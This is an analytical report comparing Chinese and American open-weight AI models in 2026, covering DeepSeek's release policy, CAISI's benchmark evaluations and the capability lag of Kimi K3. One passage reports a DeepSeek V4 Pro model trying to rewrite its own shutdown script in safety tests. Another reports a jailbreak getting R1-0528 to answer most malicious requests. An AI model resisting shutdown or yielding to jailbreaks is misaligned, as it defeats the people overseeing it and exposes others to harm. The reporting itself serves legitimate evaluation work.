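It is not obvious why a company would give away such an expensive model, since other firms can download the weights and sell access to it. Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

DeepSeek says it aims to make technology more inclusive through openness. On 3 December 2026, in a policy on the risks of its models, it argued that open weights speed up research and economic innovation and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports. DeepSeek added that users can keep their data on their own machines and that open models reduce dependence on any single system.

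There is also a commercial case for releasing open weights. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that many Chinese laboratories built their first models on Meta's Llama after ChatGPT appeared. Researchers around the world also experimented on Llama, and some of their findings helped improve its successors. Lambert writes that Qwen now has that role, so Alibaba can benefit from work it doesn't pay for. Lambert also notes that only the most successful open models gain any users. For a laboratory that is little known abroad, offering free weights is a way to get foreign customers to try its model.

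Alibaba's choices fit the commercial explanation best. It offers Qwen4-Max, its largest Qwen4 model, only through its cloud service. The first Qwen4 model with public weights is much smaller and can run on a home computer (Faisal, 2026, *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B*). Alibaba promises more open models in the series. Moonshot, by contrast, has published the weights of its largest models.

The main objection to publishing weights is safety. A company can filter dangerous requests on its own service, but those filters do not come with the weights, and nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them. In November 2026, the safety organization Concordia AI published an evaluation of a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without DeepSeek's filters and in 12% with them.

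DeepSeek's new policy is partly an answer to this objection. It requires separate approval for opening a service and for publishing weights. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek assigns a new model to one of three levels, which 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes:

- **L1:** The model is below the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish its weights.
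- **L2:** The model equals or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but is below the frontier. DeepSeek must test it without filters, apply safeguards and consider releasing it in stages. An internal ethics committee must approve the release.
- **L3:** The model has reached the frontier. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if its analysis finds a documented safety margin.

The levels depend on what other laboratories have already released. If Moonshot publishes a stronger model first, a DeepSeek model that would have been L2 can be rated L1 instead. The reasoning is presumably that a second dangerous model adds little risk once a more dangerous one is available. But if every laboratory followed this rule, each release would make the next one easier to approve. The policy is strictest for a model that catches up with the frontier, so it could delay the release that would close the gap.

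### American and European open-weight models

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b under the Apache licence in August 2025. It has 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion per token, so it is cheap to run. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis found that running its full set of tests cost more than five times as much on Kimi K2.5 as on gpt-oss-120b. In the same month, the American start-up Arcee AI began publishing Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*).

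Even so, the ten highest-scoring open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index at the end of April 2026 were all Chinese. The best two from elsewhere were Google's Gemma 4 31B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Much like Alibaba, OpenAI and Google publish small models and sell access to their best ones.

Amazon came closer on 1 December 2026 with Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion per token. Amazon (2026) says customers want open weights so they can run a model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. Amazon also rents out computing power, so it can earn money when customers run a free model on its servers.

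Amazon published scores for Ergo beside those of other open-weight models. The other models include Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, and Muse Spark Open, an open-weight relative of Meta's closed Muse Spark. The scores are percentages, except on AutomationBench-AA, which has its own scale.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | GLM-5.3 | Mistral Large 4 | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
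| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 69.5 | 59.1 | 56.6 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 62.2 | 57.8 | 49.7 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research tasks) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| FMR-Bench (tasks from Amazon's businesses) | 58.6 | 65.4 | 44.3 | 39.4 | 28.1 |

Ergo beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on only one of these four benchmarks, the private FMR-Bench. Amazon also ranks Ergo first among open-weight models on FrontierSWE v2, another software engineering benchmark. Amazon considers FMR-Bench its most objective measure and kept the test's data out of Ergo's training. Excluding the data guards against memorized answers, but Amazon chose the tasks and may have trained Ergo for similar work. Mistral Large 4, the only European model in the table, scores below GLM-5.3 on all four benchmarks, even though Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by August.

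Raschka puts Ergo 175 days behind the closed frontier on the day its weights were released. On 3 December, the gap was 177 days for Ergo and 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

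## DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026: one model, lags from two to eight months

DeepSeek published the weights of V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. A week later, CAISI put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. In June, yaroslavvb's tracker put it 2.2 months behind. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind in reasoning. Much of the disagreement comes from three of CAISI's nine benchmarks. On the other six, V4 Pro was level with an American model less than three months older.

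### The model

V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens of text, both more than twice the figures for V3. It can process a million tokens at a time, whereas DeepSeek's service limited R1 to 64,000.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two kinds of layer that reduce the memory and computation needed for long texts by shrinking the stored data about earlier tokens. One kind merges the data for neighbouring tokens and then uses only the most relevant entries. The other compresses the data much more heavily and uses all of it. At a length of one million tokens, V4 Pro needs a tenth as much memory for this data as V3.2 and 27% as much computation per token.

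DeepSeek also changed the later stages of training. It first trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and work as an agent, using fine-tuning followed by GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1. It then trained a single model to imitate all of them.

The April model was a preview, and SemiAnalysis lists a later final version, V4-Pro-0813. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens for the preview. This was cheaper than comparable American models but more expensive than Kimi K2.6 or GLM-5.1, according to Chris McGuire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026).

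### CAISI's evaluations in 2025

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. OpenAI's small GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar results, as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports.

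When testers used a common jailbreak in the evaluation's security tests, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

In December 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. A simple average of the eight benchmarks in CAISI's table gives 68% for V3.1, 73% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 81% for GPT-5. Kimi K2 Thinking slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test. But it solved 40% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, no more than V3.1, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

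Neither evaluation gave a lag in months. The gap to GPT-5 narrowed from 13 points for the first Chinese model to 9 for the second, but by the time the Kimi results came out, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all released newer flagship models. The smaller gap therefore does not show that the lag was shrinking.

### Eight months: CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and published the results on 1 May 2026. Two were private. CAISI built one, PortBench, and the other was a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish, though a few outside parties may have seen them.

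| Field | Benchmark | What the model has to do | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking challenges | 32% (estimate) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | Repair real software | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| | PortBench (private) | Rewrite a tool in another programming language | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
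| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | Solve expert-level science problems | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| | GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (private set) | Work out the rule behind a puzzle | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition problems | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| | PUMaC 2024 | Solve competition problems | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
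| | SMT 2025 | Solve competition problems | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |

The fitted ratings were 800 for V4 Pro, 749 for GPT-5.4 mini, 999 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. The model closest to V4 Pro in the table is therefore GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap American model, and their margins of error overlap. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high, so where V4 Pro succeeds half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

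To turn the rating into a lag, CAISI matched V4 Pro to an American model of similar ability, GPT-5, which was about 8.5 months older. CAISI also drew trend lines through each country's record-setting models, and these too put the Chinese models roughly eight months behind. The two lines move apart over time.

The cost comparison had changed in DeepSeek's favour since 2025. CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper in five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

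GPT-5.4 mini costs $0.75 per million tokens of new input, less than half the price of DeepSeek V4 Pro. But DeepSeek charges less for output, and it charges $0.0145 per million tokens for input that its servers have kept from an earlier request, a fifth of OpenAI's price. The discount on stored input matters for agents, which resend much of the same text at every step.

### Two to six months: the other estimates

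V4 Pro scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index of 30 April. GPT-5.5 led with 60, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each had 57. The tracker by yaroslavvb, which is built on this index, matched V4 Pro to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper Anthropic model than Opus. Sonnet 4.6 was released 2.2 months before V4 Pro, the smallest lag the tracker had recorded up to June 2026.

DeepSeek's own claims are more modest. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it estimates a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months". In DeepSeek's internal agent tests, V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Claude Opus 4.5, which was then five months old.

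CAISI contrasts its result with DeepSeek's benchmark scores, which CAISI reads as putting V4 Pro level with two-month-old models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. That is a fair reading of the scores, but it overstates the disagreement. The text of DeepSeek's report makes a more modest claim, and the top of its estimated range for the lag is only about two months below CAISI's figure.

Other estimates fall in between. AISI, the British government's AI testing body, found V4 Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 on cyber tasks, a lag of five months. Two of the fellows writing for the Council on Foreign Relations considered the model consistent with an American lead of about seven months, which is also Epoch AI's long-run average for Chinese models.

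### Why the estimates differ

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, trace the large difference in CAISI's ratings to three benchmarks: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI's scores support this. V4 Pro averages 41% on these three, compared with 56% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76% for GPT-5.5. On the other six, the averages are 88%, 87% and 92%, respectively. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so someone who saw only those six benchmarks would conclude that V4 Pro was two or three months behind.

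The three benchmarks carry more weight than their number suggests, because CAISI weights each field equally and CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only new benchmark in their field. If the weights apply to these nine benchmarks alone, those two count for a fifth of the total each and PortBench for a tenth, so together the three make up half. The three mathematics tests share a fifth, and they hardly separate the models because every score is 90% or above.

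Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0420 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424* lists the nine benchmarks in version 4.1.1 of the company's index. Only one of them, GPQA Diamond, is also among CAISI's nine. The index has no hacking challenges or abstract puzzles, but it does include realistic office work, on which Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked V4 Pro first among open-weight models.

Even so, a model can have a short lag on average and a long one on hard tasks. Artificial Analysis found wide gaps on its hardest tests. On research-level physics, the three leading open-weight models, including V4 Pro, scored between 4% and 12%, while GPT-5.5 scored 27%. On a test of factual recall that penalizes invented answers, V4 Pro scored −10 and GPT-5.5 scored +20.

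V4 Pro trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 16 points on PortBench, 17 on ARC-AGI-2 and 14 on CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI describes the last of these as a public benchmark, so the gaps can't be explained only by private questions that DeepSeek could not train on. DeepSeek's report features none of the three. DeepSeek may have tuned the model for the benchmarks it planned to report, or the model may be weaker on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

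Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suspects some of both. He presumes that the leading Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones because they want to seem close behind. He names ARC-AGI-2 as one of a few unusual tests on which open-weight models are very far behind. But he knows of many other obscure benchmarks on which they do unexpectedly well, and he thinks it is naive to attribute their success to tuning.

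**The closed model used for comparison.** The tracker counts a model's lag from the first closed model to score at least as high, which gives only a minimum, as it did for Llama 3.1 405B. A single point can also change the result a lot. GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, led the index in January 2026 with 51 points, and V4 Pro scored 52 in April. If both scores come from the same version of the index, V4 Pro narrowly passed GPT-5.2, so the tracker's rule counts from a later model. With one point less, V4 Pro's lag would have been 4.4 months instead of roughly two. The tracker uses a later version of the index with different scores, but the rule is just as sensitive there.

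DeepSeek reported a score of 80.6% for V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, according to the model directory ApX, while CAISI measured 74%. CAISI warns that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, software and token budgets. DeepSeek's figure would put V4 Pro ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 79% in CAISI's testing, but V4 Pro was five points behind when CAISI tested both. On GPQA Diamond, where the model only has to answer questions, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result of 90%.

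The trend lines, by contrast, explain almost none of the disagreement, because CAISI would have estimated a lag of about eight months without them, just by counting from GPT-5's release.

### Objections to CAISI and possible replies

CAISI is part of a government that treats Chinese AI as a rival, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda. The 2025 evaluation gave grounds for suspicion because, in NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as a comparison of American and "adversary" AI and concluded that "American AI dominates". The Decoder also points out that the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady gap between the two countries, not a widening one.

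The published method addresses part of this. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it had the results. It ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and gave every model the same agent software and token budgets. Seven of the nine benchmarks are public, so others can check those scores. CAISI also published findings favorable to DeepSeek, including its lower costs. The choice of benchmarks could still be biased, but these facts make it hard to believe that anyone adjusted the results afterwards.

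PortBench is harder to defend, since outsiders can't see its tasks or check how CAISI grades them, though CAISI has promised a detailed description. But keeping the tasks private stops developers from training on them, so a fully public PortBench would lose its main advantage. The long lag also doesn't depend on PortBench alone, because the gap is just as large on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles were written by an independent foundation.

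The estimated cyber score is a more serious weakness. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond, without saying how many, and used its statistical model to estimate the rest. This estimate may account for a fifth of the rating.

Brand and Lambert also object to the test conditions. CAISI's agent is a simple loop with command-line access, whereas developers train their models to work in fuller programs such as Claude Code. They point out that such benchmarks make moving an application to another programming language look impossible, although programmers had already used AI to move Bun, a large software project, from Zig to Rust. This is a good reason to doubt that the scores show the most each model can do, but a weaker reason to doubt the lag, because better software would presumably help the American models too. Brand thinks open-weight models are closer to the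 closed ones in real use than Lambert does.

CAISI rates models using item response theory. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the standard tools for this method were made for human exams, while AI benchmarks usually have far fewer test-takers and far more questions. CAISI fitted its ratings to 35 models, so V4 Pro's rating may be less certain than its margin of 28 points suggests. Epoch AI's index, which also uses item response theory but a different set of benchmarks, has shown a gap of three to seven months since R1, according to Brand and Lambert.

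### From eight months to six

CAISI measured a shorter lag in its next general evaluation, in July 2026. It found GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was just over six months older. China appeared to have gained about two months on the United States since April.

The scores hardly support that. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro are within about two points of each other on all seven benchmarks where both have full results. GLM-5.2 was clearly better only on CTF-Archive-Diamond, with 39% against V4 Pro's estimated 32%. CAISI had also dropped ARC-AGI-2, its only abstract reasoning benchmark, and added a second cyber benchmark. Much of the improvement probably comes from these changes, and V4 Pro might well have had a shorter lag on the July benchmarks.

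The settings may have helped too. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used special instructions supplied by Z.ai, without which the scores were 5–10% lower.

CAISI's series is therefore too uneven to show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The 2025 evaluations did not estimate the lag in months, and the two from 2026 used different tests. The series does show a persistent weakness. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, about the same as V4 Pro two months earlier and far below Claude Opus 4.6's 60%.

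### Which lag to use

For general ability, CAISI's eight months is the more informative figure, because its benchmarks include difficult tasks for which DeepSeek had probably not prepared the model. It is probably too high, though, because it depends heavily on three benchmarks, and one of those scores is an estimate. The tracker's 2.2 months is the shortest defensible lag for the mix of office work, coding and science in the Artificial Analysis index. DeepSeek's three to six months is believable for mathematics and science questions with definite answers.

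These averages are of little use for judging a particular danger. A government that wants to know when anyone will be able to download a model with a certain hacking ability should test for that ability directly, as AISI did.

A company choosing a model has less reason to care about the lag. It can buy the newer American models today, so it needs to know how well V4 Pro does the company's own kind of work and at what price. Artificial Analysis spent $1,071 running its index on V4 Pro, less than a quarter of what it spent on Claude Opus. But V4 Pro used so many tokens that most other open-weight models cost even less to run. By 31 July, V4 Pro was also no longer DeepSeek's best choice, as an update of the much smaller V4 Flash scored 50 on a revised version of the index, six points more than V4 Pro (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

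## Kimi K3, July 2026: third in the world on one index, five months behind on another

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights by 27 July, as promised. K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind two models less than six weeks old. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the American models with the closest scores were about five months old. Within days, some commentators said the American lead was gone, and others replied that K3 was still months behind.

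### The design

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Moonshot's earlier models. For each token, a router picks 16 of the 896 experts in a layer. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, estimates that 50 billion parameters are active, which matches 2.8 trillion multiplied by 16/896. The actual number is 104 billion, according to *Kimi K3*, the model card Moonshot AI released with the weights. The multiplication leaves out the parts of the network that process every token, such as the attention layers and two shared experts. With 104 billion active parameters, K3 needs about twice as much computation per token as DeepSeek V4 Pro and three times as much as Kimi K2.

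It is hard to keep all 896 experts busy. DeepSeek V3 kept its experts busy by raising or lowering each one's bonus in fixed steps, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains, and engineers had to choose the step size. Moonshot instead calculates the allocation directly from the spread of the router's scores, so its engineers don't have to choose a step size.

Moonshot also changed how the model processes earlier text. In an ordinary attention layer, stored data about earlier tokens grows with each new token. Only 24 of K3's 93 layers work this way. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory and learns which parts to overwrite as it processes text. In Kimi Linear, an experimental model from 2025, this technique cut memory use by up to 75% and made text generation up to six times as fast at a length of a million tokens. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026)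 notes that K3 has the same pattern of layers with 58 times as many parameters.

The third change is in how layers pass on their results. Normally each layer adds its output to a running total, which dilutes each layer's contribution in a deep network. K3 groups its layers into eight blocks, and each layer learns how much to draw on each earlier block. Even the deepest layers draw on at most nine sources, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), so this adds little overhead. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, a model built this way matched an ordinary one while using 20% less training computation.

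In its launch announcement, Moonshot AI (2026) says these changes and better training data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computation into ability. Outsiders can't easily check that number, because Moonshot has not published the data.

K3's weights are mostly 4-bit numbers, so the download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That is still too large for a single DGX B200, one of Nvidia's standard AI servers. Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more chips.

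### Placements and prices

Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gives the standings on 17 July. The scores for V4 Pro and the costs of the two older Chinese models come from a separate Artificial Analysis report on K3 (2026).

| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.80 |
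| Grok 4.5 | 54 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | $0.04 |

Per task, K3 cost a third as much as Fable 5 but only ten cents less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, up from $4 for Kimi K2.6. The price disappointed people who expected another very cheap Chinese model.

K3's most impressive result was finishing second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. The test is private, so Moonshot could not have trained on its tasks. But K3 averaged nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8, as Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports.

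K3 also came first in the web development ranking run by Arena, a company that shows people two models' attempts at the same web page and asks which is better. At launch it had a preliminary score of 1,679 and led six of the ranking's seven categories, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

Moonshot's announcement compared the models on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The model card added more benchmarks later in July, and the picture stayed much the same. K3 clearly beat Fable 5 on 15 of the 41 benchmarks with scores for both. These eight are a sample:

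| Benchmark | What it tests | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | Long software projects | 42.0% | 35.0% | 39.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 67.5% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 59.0% |
| BrowseComp | Finding facts on the web | 91.2% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 84.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 58.3% | 66.1% | 62.6% | 55.7% |
| Legal Research Bench | Legal research | 44.2% | 49.5% | 48.1% | 43.8% |
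| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 74.7% | 70.0% | 73.7% | 67.7% |
| HLE (without tools) | Very hard expert questions | 43.5% | 53.3% | 44.5% | 49.8% |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 23.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% | 20.9% |

K3 beat Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon, but Moonshot notes that Fable 5 hit a "fallback" on 35% of the tasks, which apparently means that its safeguards handed the work to a weaker model. The same thing happened on 40% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark that K3 won. These two wins are therefore poor evidence about the models' underlying ability, although Fable 5's paying customers may run into the same safeguards.

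### Weak results

K3 did badly in advanced mathematics. In Epoch AI's preliminary tests on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems, it scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. It also trailed the newest American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American test of hacking skills.

K3's hallucination rate was 51%, up from 39% for Kimi K2.6. The rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. K3 answered 46% of all questions correctly, compared with 33% for K2.6, so its rate applies to fewer questions. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose only from about 26% (39% of 67%) to 28% (51% of 54%).

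Moonshot also warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and that its output can become unstable if a user switches to it partway through a session with another model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 465* that K3 was brittle in a way that suggested tuning to benchmarks. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but the FrontierMath result also suggests this.

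### scaling01's two answers

scaling01 began with what Moonshot had left out. Of the 35 launch benchmarks, 24 tested vision or work as an agent. None covered long documents, hacking, biology, chemistry or how many tokens the model needs. The only dedicated mathematics test was MathVision, which uses pictures. scaling01 accepted that K3's coding was comparable to that of the American frontier models, but not that K3 was better overall than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

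The later model card includes AA-LCR, a long-document test that had been omitted earlier. K3 has the highest score of the six models listed, so at least this omission didn't hide a poor result.

scaling01 then measured the lag on two indices. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 fell between Opus 4.8, which was 49 days older, and Fable 5, which was 37 days older. That puts it five to seven weeks behind.

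K3 had no official ECI score yet, so scaling01 first estimated one from its Artificial Analysis score. The difficulty is that the Artificial Analysis index stops at 100 while the ECI has no upper limit. A straight line between them fits badly, so scaling01 transformed the index scores with this formula:

transformed score = ln(score / (100 − score))

This stretches the scale near its ends, so going from 90 to 95 now counts almost four times as much as going from 50 to 55. That makes sense if the last few points are the hardest to gain. The change cut the average error by 37% and gave K3 an ECI of 158.3, with an 80% confidence interval from 154.5 to 162.0.

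While scaling01 was writing, Epoch AI published its first test results for K3. scaling01 combined them with Moonshot's own results on other benchmarks and fitted the ECI directly. The new estimate was 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. It was lower because K3 did worse on these tests, including FrontierMath, than its Artificial Analysis score suggested.

| | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
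|---|---|---|
| Closest closed models | Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Lag behind those models | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Lag between national trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| When the trend lines cross | Late 2027 | Never |

scaling01 trusts the ECI more, since 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time consisted of agent work and short coding problems. Someone who wants a model for that kind of work has good reason to prefer the other column.

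### What the forecasts assume

The results in the last row of the table appear to conflict because the laboratories have improved at different rates on different tests. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that the Chinese laboratories had been improving faster than the American ones since about the autumn of 2025. On the ECI, Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, Z.ai 16.2, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8. If those rates continued, the Chinese models would never catch up with Anthropic's.

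Both forecasts assume that each side keeps improving at its recent pace. scaling01 offers several reasons why the Chinese pace on the Artificial Analysis index might not last. The index's benchmarks are well known and easy to train for, and following a leader is easier than advancing without one. The recent pace may also have been luck. Nobody will be able to check the predicted crossing on that version of the index, because Artificial Analysis replaced it with a harder one in October.

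The forward-looking gap depends heavily on Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted Anthropic model that scaling01 used as the target. The Chinese trend line reaches the model's estimated score, 161, eleven months after its April launch. The trend lines for two individual laboratories reach 161 sooner, Moonshot's on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after the launch, and Z.ai's on 31 December, after 8.8 months.

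Mythos Preview had no official ECI score either. scaling01 converted its score from Anthropic's version of the index and got 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. The forecast dates treat 161 as exact. At Moonshot's pace, a true score of 158 would make the date two and a half months earlier, and a score of 166 would make it more than four months later. The estimate of "roughly 8 to 11 months" is therefore less precise than it sounds.

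Including Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, also raises Anthropic's rate of improvement on the ECI from 18.1 points a year to 25. Both rates are higher than Moonshot's or Z.ai's, so the conclusion that Chinese models were not catching up on the index holds either way.

### Epoch AI's official score

Using data from 1 September, Epoch AI gives K3 an ECI of 157.3, almost two points above scaling01's estimate. K3 still scores between GPT-5.3-Codex (156.2) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6), so the estimated lag is still 4.4 to 5.3 months. It is now about halfway between them, which suggests a lag of 4.9 months.

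Despite its higher score, K3 was no closer to the leader than scaling01 had thought. Fable 5's score also rose, from about 160 in July to 162.5, and K3's distance from it grew slightly, from 4.5 points to 5.2. Epoch AI fits all its scores together, so new results can shift the whole scale.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. At the bottom of that range, the first closed model to score at least as high would be GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, making the lag seven months. At the top, it would be GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, making the lag less than three months.

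K3 ranks third on the Artificial Analysis index but eighth on the ECI, behind seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic that were already out on 16 July. On both indices, Moonshot ranked third among AI companies, ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. The indices differ mainly on whether K3 scores higher than the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in the spring.

No Chinese model had reached 161 by 1 September. This does not count against scaling01's forecasts, which gave dates from December onwards. The next best Chinese model after K3 was Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, at 156.4.

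### "America's lead is gone"

The boldest headline was Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. The article relied mainly on Arena's web development ranking and on Arena's text ranking, where K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), White House technology adviser David Sacks also cited the web development result when he argued for light regulation and warned that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race.

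Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce (*Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*).

Arena's rankings can't support a claim about AI in general, because comparing two web pages doesn't show how either model would do on a hard proof or a long hacking task. The headline also claimed more than Moonshot did. In its announcement, Moonshot conceded that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", naming Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

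Most specialists gave a lag in months:

- Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, thought the gap had shrunk from six to nine months to perhaps three to five.
- The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at four months or more, with six as the best guess.
- Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, found K3 about as good at coding as the best public models of early 2026, as The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports. That implies a lag of roughly four to six months.
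- Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that China was staying six to eight months behind.
- The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by thezvi, estimated about eight months for the quality of K3's pre-training alone, and thezvi thought the later stages of training were closer to the frontier.

thezvi also argued that K3 was no surprise, because its unofficial ECI score was exactly on the Chinese trend line. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, likewise placed it about where he had expected. This is a good answer to people who thought that K3 had changed the race overnight. It says less about how close China was, since a follower can stay on its trend line and still be close behind.

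The headlines were partly right. Below its title, the Axios article made the narrower claim that K3 had caught up with models that "defined the U.S. frontier just weeks ago". That was true on the Artificial Analysis index, where K3 scored one point higher than Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best generally available model until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Fedasiuk's "weeks" fits the same index. K3 also came second on a private test of office work, which makes its index score hard to dismiss as a product of tuning. Even thezvi, who called the Axios headline wrong, thought the gap was the smallest so far.

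The American lead in July was therefore about five months in general ability, give or take two, and only weeks in some kinds of office work and coding. That narrower gap did not last long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, with an ECI of 161.6, on 24 July, before anyone outside Moonshot could download K3.

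## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the change to private tests, October 2026

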